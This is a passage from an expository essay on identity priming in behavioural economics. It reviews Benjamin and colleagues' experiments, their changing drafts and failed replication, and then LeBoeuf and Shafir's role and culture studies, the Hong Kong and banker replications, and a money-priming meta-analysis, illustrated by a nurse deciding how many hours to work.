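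The model also leaves out resistance. A prime always adds to affiliation, so it always moves the choice towards the norm. But Ana may notice that the assistant has brought up her health and resent it. A negative prime could represent this by lowering the weight from 0.2 to 0.1, which would give an answer of 49. Even a weight of zero would only give 50, so the formula can't produce a defiant answer such as 52. Benjamin, Choi and Fisher chose a subtle prime partly because earlier research had found that subtle cues produce conformity more reliably than blatant ones, and a question that names an identity is not subtle.

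Finally, nobody can observe the baseline directly. An experiment's control group doesn't show it, because people who have seen no prime still have their usual affiliations. With one identity influencing her, Ana's unprompted answer was 48, while her baseline was 50. Even if someone found the baseline, it would be unclear whether it was her true preference.

An observer can't work it out from her two answers, 48 and 45, either. A baseline of 60 and a norm of 40 would produce both answers if the weight rose from 0.6 to 0.75, and so would a baseline of 49 and a norm of 44 if the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.8. If health were the only identity involved, the observer could at least say that the baseline was 48 or more, since the cue moved her away from it. But if a professional norm of 60 also affects her answers, Ana's baseline could be 45, with the professional norm raising her unprompted answer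 to 48 and the health cue bringing it back down to 45.

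## Experiments on patience, risk and religion, and their replications

Benjamin and colleagues' formula predicts which way a salient identity will move a choice, but only experiments can show that a salient identity affects choices at all. For their experiments, they adapted a questionnaire that the psychologists Margaret Shih, Todd Pittinsky and Nalini Ambady had used in a 1999 study of maths performance.

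### A questionnaire before a maths test

Shih and her colleagues gave 46 Asian American women a maths test. Just before the test, some of the women answered questions about their family and ethnic background, some about living on mixed or single-sex floors, and a control group about neither. According to common American stereotypes, Asians are good at maths and women are bad at it. The women who answered the ethnicity questions got the highest share of their attempted answers right, those who answered the gender-related questions got the lowest, and the control group came in between. The questionnaires accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct answers.

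People don't choose their maths scores the way Ana chooses her number of hours, but a maths test is still a reasonable place to check whether a few background questions can affect what people do next. Other researchers have repeated this study with larger samples.

Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014), in *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, analysed the scores of 158 Asian women at six universities in the south-eastern United States. The groups ranked in the same order as in the original study, but the differences were not significant, and the questionnaires accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores. The registered plan also included a separate analysis of the 127 women who knew both stereotypes. Their accuracy was 63% after the ethnicity questions, 55% in the control group and 51% after the gender questions. The 12-point gap between the ethnicity and gender groups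 was significant.

These women are worth looking at separately because a woman who has never heard that Asians are supposed to be good at maths can't be reminded of it by thinking about her ethnicity. Shih and her colleagues had offered this explanation for finding no effect among 19 Asian women who had recently immigrated to Canada, but with so few people they would probably have missed an effect even if there was one.

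However, most of the women in the replication answered the questions about stereotypes after the test. Women who had just done badly might have been more likely to report having heard that men are better at maths, so their scores could have affected whether they were counted as knowing the stereotype. Gibson and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. They also reported that 108 of the women failed to identify the theme of the questionnaire they had filled in. This could mean that the cue works unnoticed, but they acknowledged that if they had found no effect, the same fact might have been a reason to distrust the result.

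Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, avoided the timing problem by asking 139 Asian women at Berkeley about the stereotypes before they came to the laboratory. Accuracy was 46% after the ethnicity questions, 50% in the control group and 43% after the gender questions. None of the differences was significant, and the control group did best, unlike in the original study. There was also no significant effect among the 106 women who knew both stereotypes.

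The two replications' results are more similar than their headline conclusions. Among women who knew both stereotypes, the gap between the ethnicity and gender groups was 0.53 standard deviations in the south-eastern study and 0.27 at Berkeley, and the uncertainty range around the Berkeley figure includes 0.53. The average gap, weighted by sample size, is about 0.4 among these women and about 0.2 among all the women. So there may be a modest effect on people who know the stereotype, but the evidence comes mostly from one of the two studies, and from an analysis with a weakness in its timing.

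### Patience at Harvard

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know whether identity norms help explain economic differences between groups. Asian Americans, for example, tend to get more education than white Americans and are more likely to use tax-deferred savings accounts. If being Asian American involves a norm of patience, bringing that identity to mind should make Asian Americans more willing to wait for money.

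The participants were 71 Harvard undergraduates of Asian descent and 66 of white descent. A random half answered the questions about family languages and generations, and the others answered the control questions. Each student then made 46 choices between a smaller sum of money and a larger sum a week later. The smaller sum was $3 or $7, available either immediately or after a week. Another 18 choices, between a certain $4 and a chance of winning $8, measured attitudes to risk. The experimenters picked one choice at random and paid the student by cheque, post-dated if the student had chosen to wait. The students therefore had a small reason to choose what they really preferred, unlike participants who only state their intentions.

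Asian American students in the control group took the earlier payment in 26% of the choices, and those who had answered the questions about their families took it in 13%. The median student required weekly interest of 8.8% to wait in the control group and 2.1% in the other group. On $3, that is about 28 cents extra compared with about 6 cents. The questions made no difference to the choices about risk.

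White students took the earlier payment in 21% of the choices after the control questions and 27% after the family questions, a difference that was not significant. Benjamin and colleagues took this as evidence that the family questions don't simply make everyone more patient. But only 3% of the white students who answered them came from homes where people spoke a language other than English, compared with 84% of the Asian Americans. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledged in a 2008 draft that the questions may not have made ethnicity salient to many white students at all. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the questions brought to mind for the Asian Americans. A student who has just written about the languages her grandparents speak might think of their hopes for her and become more patient for that reason, without thinking of herself as Asian American.

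### Race and gender at Temple and Michigan

The other experiment involved 280 students at Temple University and 231 at the University of Michigan. Some social scientists, including the economist Thomas Sowell, had argued that black Americans whose families have lived in the United States for generations have a norm of impatience, and that recent black immigrants do not. Benjamin and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately, classing 71 of the black students as "native" and 53 as immigrants, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born abroad.

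To make race salient, the experimenters asked students to state their race, say whether they would prefer a roommate of their own or a different race, and list three advantages of each. To make gender salient, they asked similar questions about mixed and single-sex floors, and they asked the control group about living on or off campus. The students then chose between $10 and a larger sum a week later, and between $1 for certain and an even chance of winning more. Some gambles offered the same choices at a hundred times the stakes, but students were paid for one of these only if they correctly guessed two spins of a roulette wheel.

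The race questions made native black students more patient, the opposite of what Sowell's argument implied. At Temple, the median weekly interest they required fell from 23.2% to 10.9%. The questions had no significant effect on the patience of white or immigrant black students, or on any group's attitude to risk. The gender questions had no significant effect on men or women.

The result for native black students is weaker than it looks. When Benjamin and colleagues counted choices, the share of early payments fell from 64% to 51%, which was not significant. The effect became significant in a regression that used the interest rate offered in each choice. They had a good statistical reason to prefer the regression, but a result that depends on the method deserves less trust. The effect was also large at Michigan but small and non-significant at Temple, where they had collected data first.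 The difference between the native students' response and the immigrants' was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.10), so the data only weakly support the claim that the questions affected one group and not the other.

The experiment was also a weak test of the theory. Benjamin and colleagues inferred the norm from the direction of the shift, so they would have concluded that the norm was impatience if the native black students had become less patient. They would therefore have mistaken a random fluctuation in either direction for evidence about black identity.

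Depending on the group, between 35% and 53% of the students also expressed some doubt that their choices would affect their pay or that a later payment would arrive. Benjamin and colleagues think their own lack of close connection with either university contributed to this. In later experiments at one of their own institutions, about 80% of students believed them. They didn't measure belief at Harvard, where a fellow undergraduate ran the experiment.

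### How the headline changed

Including or excluding these doubters changed the paper's main findings. In the 2008 draft, Benjamin and colleagues left them out of the main analysis of the Temple and Michigan data, arguing that people who don't expect to be paid choose less carefully. The version published in 2010 included the doubters in the main analysis and reported the results without them as a secondary analysis.

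| Group and outcome | 2008 draft | 2010 version |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Americans, patience | More patient | More patient |
| Native black students, patience | No significant change | More patient |
| Native black students, risk | More cautious | No significant change |
| White students, patience | More patient | No significant change |
| Men and women, risk | Moved towards what they believed was typical of their gender | No significant change on average |

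Both decisions are defensible. Dropping the doubters removed 41% of the native black students from the patience analysis, and Benjamin and colleagues later pointed out that asking people whether they had believed a promise may itself make them doubt it. They also published enough detail for readers to compare the results. But someone who read only the abstracts would have learned in 2008 that thinking about race made native black students more risk-averse, and in 2010 that it made them more patient.

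Even the practical example in the conclusion changed. Both versions describe a black worker who is enrolling in a retirement plan while a passing cue has made race salient to him. In 2008, Benjamin and colleagues suggested that he might choose more conservative investments, and in the later version, a higher savings rate. They added that people rarely revise such decisions, so a momentary cue could affect him for years. If so, it matters which version is right, especially to a policymaker considering such cues as a way to encourage saving, a possibility that both versions raise.

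In the 2008 experiment on gender, men who thought of men as cautious became more cautious after the gender questions, compared with men who didn't. The formula predicts this when people disagree about a norm, but the effect was significant at Temple (p = 0.04) and nearly absent at Michigan (p = 0.76).

The number of comparisons matters too. The main regressions in the 2010 version test a prime 14 times, four on the Harvard data and ten on the Temple and Michigan data. If no prime had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level. A strict correction divides 5% by 14, which lowers the threshold to about 0.4%. The effect on Asian Americans' patience easily meets this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.02%, but the effect on native black students' patience doesn't, at about 0.9%. The correction covers only the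 tests in the paper, and the history of the drafts shows that other reasonable analyses were available.

### The failed replication and the SCORE project

The Harvard result was therefore the best evidence in the paper. It was the same in both versions and large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. But with about 35 Asian American students in each condition, a difference had to be at least about half a standard deviation to be significant. If the true effect was 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would probably have missed it, and any significant result in the right direction would have been at least twice the true effect.

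FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, lists one replication of Benjamin and colleagues' paper in its online atlas. Fiala and colleagues (2026) collected new data, and the atlas classes the replication as a failure because the main results were "not robust to the new data". The entry doesn't include the sample size, statistical power, estimates or which results they tested, so it is unclear whether the new effects were absent, smaller than the originals or in the opposite direction.

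If the replication was large and found an effect close to zero, the original claim would have little support. If the replication was small, or found an effect a third as large, the theory could still be broadly right even if the reported size was badly wrong. A defender could also argue that the new participants had different norms from the Harvard students, but then the Harvard result wouldn't tell us much about other people.

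Fiala and colleagues did their work for SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that assesses the credibility of social science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, describes SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. A replication counted as successful if it found a significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 55.1% of the claims replicated, as did 49.3% of the papers when each paper had equal weight. For another 9.7% of the papers, the replications found a significant result with the opposite pattern, and for about 40% they found no significant effect.

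A failed replication is therefore an ordinary outcome and doesn't suggest that Benjamin and colleagues were unusually careless. Tyner and colleagues found success rates between about 43% and 63% in every discipline they examined. The rate also depended on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% of papers across the 13 definitions they tried.

Effect sizes may be more informative than the success rate. Where Tyner and colleagues could express results as correlations, the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. They expected some decline because they had chosen only positive findings to repeat, and findings that reach significance by luck tend to be overestimates, but this drop is large. Suppose that nurses' preferred hours have a standard deviation of 8, and that a random half of the nurses answer a question that makes parenthood salient. A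 correlation of 0.25 between the wording and the answers would mean that the two halves differ by about 4 hours on average, and a correlation of 0.10 would mean a difference of about 1.6 hours.

Most of SCORE's replications were large enough to detect the original effect, with a median power of 99.6%, but they could still miss a smaller one. A study with 285 participants would detect a correlation of 0.25 about 99% of the time but a correlation of 0.10 only about 39% of the time. A failed replication of this kind is therefore strong evidence that the original estimate was too high but weak evidence that there is no effect. Without Fiala and colleagues' estimates, it is reasonable to conclude that Benjamin and colleagues' original figures are too large, but less so to conclude that identity cues have no influence on patience.

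### Religion

In a separate study, Benjamin, Choi and Fisher applied the same approach to religion, with more participants and a different prime. Economists and sociologists have long linked religion to trust, thrift, generosity and hard work, but religious people differ from others in many other ways, so it is hard to know whether religion causes these traits. The experiment tested whether thinking about religion has an effect.

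The 827 participants, all Cornell students, began by unscrambling ten sentences. For half of them, five of the sentences had religious content, such as "the dessert was divine". In the earlier check, this puzzle had led more students to list religion among the most important aspects of their identity. After the experiment, 264 participants described themselves as Protestants or other non-Catholic Christians (the researchers call them all Protestants), 199 as Catholics, 95 as Jews and 269 as atheists or agnostics. About 90% believed they would be paid as promised, a much higher share than at Temple and Michigan.

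The clearest effects were in a common fund game. Students in groups of four received $1 each and could put any part of it into the fund. The experimenters doubled the total and shared it equally. A student who contributed a dollar got only 50 cents back from it, but the group earned the most if everyone contributed the full dollar. Protestants gave 15 cents more after the religious sentences, and Catholics gave 18 cents less. These shifts match earlier claims that Protestantism encourages people to contribute to public goods and Catholicism discourages it.

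However, the Catholics may not have been following a norm about giving. Before contributing, students guessed how much the others in their group would give, and Catholics who had seen the religious sentences guessed 12 cents lower. When the researchers controlled for these guesses, the sentences had no significant effect on what Catholics gave. The sentences may have made Catholics more pessimistic about other people, and therefore less willing to contribute. In the formula, this would change the baseline, not the weight of a norm, so we couldn't infer what Catholics think a good Catholic should do from the direction of the shift. But students weren't paid for accurate guesses, and a student who had already decided to give little might have justified it by expecting little from others.

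The results on risk are harder to interpret as effects of identity. Catholics became somewhat less cautious, but the change was significant at the 5% level only when the researchers adjusted for gender. Atheists and agnostics, mostly the agnostics, became less cautious by slightly more, although they have no religious affiliation for the cue to strengthen. Benjamin, Choi and Fisher suggest that the sentences might have reminded some of them of the faith they grew up in, but decline to interpret the result. If the cue can change the choices of people who lack the identity, it may be working through something else, such as the mood of the words, and that could also be true for the Catholics.

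In a game that paired a "manager" with an "employee", Jewish students who had seen the religious sentences responded more strongly to higher pay. For each extra dollar in wages, they spent about 11 cents of their own money to work harder, compared with 5 cents in the control group. The researchers had not predicted this, and only some of the 95 Jewish students played the game. The effect occurred mainly among those who rarely attended services. It was one of the study's clearest effects, which is surprising because the researchers had worried that words such as "spirit" and "divine" would be less relevant to Jewish identity.

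The sentences had no significant effect on patience in any group, although the earlier experiments had found an effect on patience. They also had no significant effect on how many anagrams students tried to solve for money, a test of the "Protestant work ethic", or on how much of a dollar they gave to a stranger. Shariff and Norenzayan had earlier found that the same kind of puzzle made people more generous to strangers. When Benjamin, Choi and Fisher combined their data with the earlier studies, the average effect was about 2 cents in the dollar and not significant.

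Later research supports the finding on generosity. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (2018) reports two new experiments and a meta-analysis, which found that implicit religious cues did not increase giving among either religious or non-religious participants. Explicit cues may have slightly increased giving among religious participants. A sentence puzzle may be too subtle a cue, in which case openly mentioning an identity could still have an effect.

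The main analysis covers seven outcomes in four groups, or 28 tests, and the researchers treat six results as effects, including the borderline one on Catholics and risk. If the sentences had no effect, about 1.4 of the 28 tests would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The researchers also tested whether all the effects could be zero at once and rejected that possibility (p = 0.006). This is good evidence that the sentences affected some participants, but the test included the unexplained result among atheists and agnostics, and it doesn't identify which individual effects are real.

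The findings on religion also changed between versions. In a draft from September 2009, Benjamin and colleagues reported that religion made Catholics more reciprocal at work, with suggestive evidence of the same for Protestants. By 2012 only the result for Jewish students remained. The change may be innocent, since the experiment continued until December 2009 and the later version could draw on more data. The results of the contribution game are more stable, appearing in the draft, the 2012 version and the article published in 2016. Even so, the Spanish study *Religious Pro-Sociality?* (2014), which reviews the experiment, describes its results as "unclear".

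### How much confidence these studies deserve

The experiments give reasonable support to the claim that a brief cue can bring an identity to mind, and the check on the religious puzzle tested this directly. They give much less support to the claim that the cue then changes choices in a predictable way.

The effect on Catholics' and Protestants' contributions now deserves the most confidence of these findings, although it comes from a single university. The effect on Asian Americans' patience had the strongest statistics in the original paper, but it came from 71 students and the replication of that paper failed. The true effect is probably considerably smaller than the original figure of a 14-point drop in impatient choices. The findings on black students deserve little weight because they depend on whether the analysis includes people who doubted the payments. Shih and colleagues' effect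 may exist among people who know the stereotypes, but it is about performance and doesn't show that preferences change.

An experiment can find no effect of a cue even where identity matters a great deal. Benjamin, Choi and Fisher give the example of a strictly observant Jew who is offered pork. The offer itself brings his religion to mind and he refuses, so an extra religious cue changes nothing, even though his identity fully determines his choice. Likewise, growing up Korean may give someone a taste for spicy food without any sense that a good Korean ought to eat it, and reminding her that she is Korean wouldn't make her want more. For Ana, a letter from a hospital about a nursing post probably brings her profession to mind already, so adding "as a professional" to the question might change her answer less than adding "as a parent" would.

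This argument defends the idea that identity matters, but it doesn't help predict the effect of a cue. These experiments are a poor guide to that, because the direction of the effect has differed between groups and between analyses of the same data, and the most impressive estimate has not held up. Studies of bankers and meta-analyses of priming provide further evidence, but these experiments alone would not justify expecting a background questionnaire to move Ana's answer from 32 hours to 45. A shift of an hour or two would be more believable, but it would still be hard to predict whether she would ask for more hours or fewer.

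## Experiments on family, cultural and professional roles

The experiments on patience, risk and generosity used cues about ethnicity, race, gender or religion, but Ana's difficulty is mostly about roles. LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010), in *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, reminded participants of either a role, such as student or family member, or a culture, such as Chinese or American. In both cases, participants' choices became more consistent with the identity they had in mind.

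### Scholars and socialisers

Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, describes earlier experiments he ran with LeBoeuf. One involved undergraduates, who are at university both to study and to have fun. Half answered a survey on topics such as co-ed bathrooms in the dorms, meant to bring their social lives to mind. The other half answered a survey about political issues that affect students, meant to make them think of themselves as scholars. Everyone then made hypothetical choices between something serious and something frivolous, such as *The Economist* or *Cosmopolitan*, and the film *Before Night Falls* or the light comedy *Chocolat*. Students who had taken the political survey chose the serious item significantly more often.

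A simpler explanation is that someone who has just given her views on politics might want *The Economist* because politics is on her mind, whether or not she is thinking of herself as a scholar. But the surveys affected only students who identified strongly with the identities in question. If the political survey had only reminded students of politics, it should have affected the others too. Still, students who see themselves as scholars may also be more interested in politics, so the simpler explanation remains possible.

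LeBoeuf and Shafir compared two cues with each other, so we can't tell whether the political survey made students more serious, the dorm survey made them more frivolous, or both. Similarly, Ana answered 32 hours as a parent and 45 as a professional, but we can't tell how far either wording moved her from what she would have said unprompted.

The "conflicting choices" are also an inference from comparing groups. Suppose that 60% of the students chose *The Economist* after the political survey and 50% after the dorm survey (these figures are invented). At least 10% of students would then have chosen differently if they had answered the other survey, though nobody could say which ones. The true share could be larger, because some students might have switched in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

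### Chinese and American

Participants in the cultural experiment were born in China, Taiwan or another East Asian country and had lived in the United States for an average of 15.7 years. A random half received everything in Chinese and answered questions such as where they were born and which Chinese landmark they had visited or would like to visit. The others received everything in English and answered similar questions about American landmarks and the town where they now lived.

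All of them then responded to four scenarios. They chose between a car in an unusual colour and one in a traditional colour, and between a new restaurant dish and the traditional meal. They also said whether they would return a favour, and whether they would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Earlier research had found that East Asians tend to prefer things that blend in, and that people from collectivist cultures cooperate more. LeBoeuf and Shafir scored the answers from 0 for the "Chinese" option to 1 for the "American" one. The average was higher among those whose American identity they had evoked (p < 0.003).

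This result is stronger than the borderline ones on race and risk in Benjamin and colleagues' experiments, but it is hard to attribute to identity alone because the language changed along with the questions. Someone reading in Chinese about a restaurant may picture a family dinner at a Chinese restaurant, where the traditional meal is the obvious order. Her choice would then reflect the situation she pictured, and her idea of how a Chinese person should behave might play no part. The single score also doesn't show whether all four scenarios contributed to the difference or just one or two.

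### Family and savings

The experiment closest to Ana's situation was a pilot at a food bank in Trenton, New Jersey. Sixty women who were clients there answered a few questions about either their social lives (such as whether they had a favourite place to hang out) or their families (such as whom they lived with and felt closest to). They then said how interested they would be in a savings account with a minimum monthly deposit, an evening course on managing money, and similar offers. The women asked about their families made more "responsible" choices, but the difference fell just short of significance (p < 0.07), and Shafir calls the results "highly preliminary".

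With about 30 women in each group, the pilot could reliably detect only a large effect. The effect, if real, could have occurred because the women thought that a good mother saves, or because being asked whom they lived with reminded them of the people who would benefit from the savings. Either way, asking family questions on an intake form just before offering a savings account could influence whether people accept it.

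Shafir also points out that outside the laboratory, people's salient identity is rarely random. Generals make military decisions while thinking of themselves as soldiers, and investors make financial decisions surrounded by talk of money. He expects this to make their decisions more extreme than their "true average". Ana's three answers average about 38 hours, but if the hospital always discusses hours with her during a shift, it will keep hearing something close to 45 and miss the lower answers she may give at home.

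Calling 38 her true average assumes that all her identities count equally and that their average is what she really wants. Shafir writes that a person's choices should reflect "the wishes of the self as a whole". His experiments measure how far choices shift, but they can't show whether such a self exists or what it would choose.

Shafir's other evidence about real situations can be interpreted in more than one way. Ross and Ward found that people cooperated less in a game like the prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Wall Street" game than when it was called the "community" game. Shafir suggests that the name "Wall Street" gave players a competitive identity. But players may instead have inferred from the name how their opponents would play, just as the religious sentences may have led Catholic students at Cornell to expect less generosity from their groups.

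### Who shifted, and how they felt afterwards

LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk found that cues affected only people who held the identity in question and identified with it. This suggests that the cues worked through identity, since a mere reminder of a topic would probably affect other people too. By contrast, the religious sentences changed the choices of atheists and agnostics.

The finding doesn't test Benjamin and colleagues' formula, which allows people with a strong affiliation to respond either more or less than others to a cue. But it does suggest a shape for $w(s)$, the weight that a norm gets at each strength of affiliation. If people with almost no affiliation don't respond, the curve must be nearly flat near $s = 0$, as it is when $w(s) = s^2$. A cue that adds 0.1 to an affiliation of zero then gives the norm a weight of only 0.01. If Ana doesn't think of herself as someone who values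 health, the words "as someone who values health" should barely affect her answer.

LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk also found that participants were less satisfied with what they had chosen if the identity on their mind when they evaluated or consumed it was different from the one on their mind when they chose it. Ana might accept the longer hours on the ward, where she thinks as a professional, and judge the decision at home, where she thinks as a parent.

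The formula predicts this result, although Benjamin and colleagues used it to explain choices and not satisfaction. In the earlier example, Ana's baseline is 50 hours and her health norm is 40. She says 48 when the norm has a weight of 0.2, and 45 when a mention of health raises the weight to 0.5. Suppose she accepts 48 hours and later reviews the decision with health on her mind. Her total penalty is

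$$0.5 \times (48-50)^2 + 0.5 \times (48-40)^2 = 34$$

compared with 25 if she had accepted 45. Now suppose she accepts 45 with health on her mind and reviews it on an ordinary day. Her penalty is

$$0.8 \times (45-50)^2 + 0.2 \times (45-40)^2 = 25$$

compared with 16 if she had accepted 48. In both cases the mismatch costs her 9, the square of the 3-hour gap between the two answers.

Ana's dissatisfaction wouldn't show that she had chosen with the wrong identity in mind, because she would have been just as dissatisfied if she had chosen with the other identity in mind and then reviewed the decision with the first.

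### Cultural cues in Hong Kong

LeBoeuf and Shafir's cultural experiment rested on the assumption that people who know two cultures can switch between them when something brings one to mind. Much of the evidence for this comes from Hong Kong, where British rule until 1997 mixed Western influences with Chinese culture. That year, Hong and colleagues published experiments in which Hong Kong students looked at Chinese icons such as the Great Wall, American icons such as Mickey Mouse, or neutral pictures such as clouds. The students then saw a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, whether the others were chasing it (low scores) or it was leading them (high scores).

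Cultural psychologists have found that Westerners tend to explain behaviour by a person's own traits, and East Asians by outside pressures. The students' ratings fitted this pattern, averaging 7.22 after the American pictures, 6.74 after the neutral ones and 6.28 after the Chinese ones.

In *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) repeated the test in six experiments with 2,671 people in total. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all six. The first experiment used the original cultural pictures with students, and the second used a newer set. The third recruited people aged 30 or over, in case a more bicultural upbringing had had a lasting effect. The last three used a version of the fish picture that made the leading fish stand out, because earlier work had found the effect only with such a picture. The fifth was also entirely in English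 and the sixth entirely in Chinese, so that the language couldn't counteract the pictures' effect.

None of the six replications found the original effect. In the first, the averages were 8.83 after American pictures, 8.73 after neutral ones and 8.66 after Chinese ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. In the second, people who saw the Chinese pictures were significantly more inclined to think the fish was leading, the opposite of the prediction.

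Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales then combined the six results. On the rating scale, the Chinese and Western groups differed by 0.035 standard deviations in the direction opposite to the prediction, compared with 0.38 in the predicted direction in the original study. Participants had also explained the fish's behaviour in their own words, and the combined difference there was 0.036, again opposite to the prediction, compared with 0.72 in the predicted direction originally. Given the standard errors, an effect in the predicted direction larger than about 0.06 standard deviations is unlikely on either measure. This limit assumes that the true effect is the same in all six experiments, and their results vary enough that it may be slightly too low.

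Given the sample sizes, bad luck is unlikely to explain why all six experiments failed to detect the effect. If the true effect had been as large as the original study implied, each experiment would have had between a 70% and a 90% chance of detecting it, and the chance of all six missing it would have been roughly 1 in 30,000.

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think it unlikely that the original finding was a false positive, because other researchers reproduced it in the early 2000s and more recent work is consistent with it. They think the most likely explanation is that Hong Kong has changed. In surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021. If young people no longer see themselves as Chinese, pictures of the Great Wall have no identity to make salient. This would fit LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk's finding that cues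 for an identity affect only people who identify with it.

However, if this were the whole explanation, the pictures should still have affected participants with a strong sense of being Chinese. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales checked whether the effect depended on how strongly participants felt Chinese or Western, and found no support for this. Participants in the fourth experiment also still felt influenced by Chinese culture, rating its influence at 4.55 out of 7, close to the 4.95 they gave Western culture. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales describe the social explanation as speculative. It seems at least as likely that the original studies, which had relatively small samples, greatly overestimated the effect.

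These results don't directly contradict the finding on Chinese Americans. Explaining why a fish swims ahead is not a choice, and the answer has no consequences. In Oyserman's terms, the fish question concerns the readiness to interpret experience in ways that fit an identity, while the questions about the car, the meal and the favour concern the readiness to act. A cue might affect one without affecting the other. The participants also differed. LeBoeuf and Shafir studied immigrants who had moved from one culture to another, a group that Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales suggest for future research.

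But the Hong Kong experiments do weaken the case for the Chinese American result. Both sets of experiments were based on the idea that a few cultural reminders are enough to switch how someone thinks. If looking at a series of cultural pictures and writing about them can't change how people see a fish, it is harder to believe that naming a landmark changes what they want to eat, unless the language was responsible.

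### Bankers and coin tosses

The best-known dispute concerns professional identity. In 2014, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal published an experiment on the honesty of Swiss bankers. Cohn and Maréchal, both economists, also wrote the review that defends priming as a method. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, a 2019 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes both the 2014 experiment and a later attempt to repeat it.

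Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal asked some of 200 bankers about their work and the others about their leisure time. Each banker then tossed a coin several times in private and reported the results online. Before each toss, they learned whether heads or tails would earn a reward, so they could make more money by lying. Bankers asked about work behaved more dishonestly than those asked about leisure. Professionals in other sectors did not become more dishonest after thinking about work, and the researchers attributed the difference to the culture of banking.

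Nobody can tell whether a particular banker lied, since an honest person may be lucky, but lying shows up in a large group. If people misreport a share $c$ of their losing tosses as wins, the expected share of reported wins is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2}$$

A group that reports 55% wins has probably misreported about 10% of its losses. If 100 people toss a coin ten times each, the share of wins will usually fall between about 47% and 53% by chance, so 55% would be suspicious. The method works well for comparing groups but can't show which bankers the questions affected. So the researchers couldn't look for the pattern LeBoeuf and Shafir found by checking whether the bankers who lied were those who identified most strongly with their profession.

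Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the same experiment with 1,282 people in the Asia Pacific region, the Middle East and Europe. Of these, 768 were bankers, nearly four times as many as in the original study. They reported no significant difference in dishonesty between bankers who had thought about work and those who had thought about leisure. Whether the reward went to the banker or to charity also made no difference.

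This doesn't settle what happened in Switzerland. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. The Max Planck Institute acknowledges that after the publicity around the 2014 study, perhaps only banks confident in their culture said yes, which made it hard to test the original findings rigorously. The study therefore covers 768 bankers but only a small and probably unrepresentative sample of banks.

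The two results are compatible if norms differ between banks. Suppose employees at one bank believe a good banker takes every advantage, while employees at another believe a good banker is scrupulous. Asking both groups the same questions about work would make the first less honest and leave the second unchanged or make it more honest. The title of Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo's paper suggests an explanation of this kind. Members of the public in their study did not expect bankers to be more dishonest than medical doctors, whereas those in the Swiss study did.

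This explanation could fit almost any result. It would be more convincing if, before the experiment, researchers asked bankers what their colleagues consider acceptable and used the answers to predict which banks would respond to the cue. The public's expectations are a poor substitute, because a banker's identity norm depends on what she thinks is expected of a banker, and she may know that outsiders are wrong about this. Repeating the experiment at the kinds of bank that refused to take part would also help, though these are the least likely to agree.

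If norms vary in this way, asking Ana to answer "as a professional" could raise her number at a hospital where nurses admire colleagues who cover every extra shift, and lower it at one where nurses think a good nurse refuses unsafe hours.

### What the meta-analysis of money priming shows

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of 246 experiments on whether reminding people of money changes what they think, feel or do. The combined estimate should be more reliable than the result of any single experiment. In a typical experiment, some participants see pictures of banknotes and others see blank paper, and then everyone makes a decision, such as how much to give to charity. Psychologists had proposed that thinking about money makes people more self-sufficient, and so less willing to help others and keener to work alone.

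The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.36. If nurses' preferred hours have a standard deviation of 8, an effect of that size would move their answers by about two and a half hours.

Several details suggest that 0.31 is too high. When researchers had predicted that money would affect only certain people, such as those with high social status, the main analysis used the group with the largest predicted effect. Lodder and colleagues call this a liberal approach and report a more conservative analysis in an appendix. They also note that many of the studies lacked clear predictions, which makes it easier for researchers to settle on whichever analysis produces an effect.

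The larger problem is publication bias, which means that researchers mostly submit, and journals mostly publish, significant results. A small study, like the Harvard experiment on patience, reaches significance only if it finds a large difference. Suppose the true effect of a cue is 0.1 standard deviations and many teams test it with 40 people in each group. If journals publish only the significant results in the predicted direction, the published studies will show an average effect of more than 0.5. Combining those studies would make the inflated average look very precise.

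Researchers can look for signs that studies with disappointing results are missing. Without such bias, large studies should cluster around the true effect, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. If the small studies are mostly on the high side, the disappointing ones are probably missing. Lodder and colleagues found this asymmetry, and two other tests suggested bias. An earlier analysis by Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks found that 85% of the results in one list of supportive experiments were significant, although their statistical power should have produced only about 70%.

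Lodder and colleagues searched for unpublished studies, wrote to researchers and advertised for results, which should have reduced publication bias but couldn't remove it. When they divided the experiments by design, the effect appeared to be present in some types, absent in others and a product of bias in others. It was largest in laboratory studies where participants handled real money and researchers measured their behaviour. Other researchers had failed to reproduce money's supposed effect on support for the existing economic system in several large replication projects. One project tried five ways of reminding people of money, and none consistently made a difference.

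The meta-analysis is good evidence about the quality of priming research and a reason to discount striking results from small experiments, including those on roles and culture. It also suggests that stronger cues have larger effects, since handling banknotes had more effect than subtler reminders of money.

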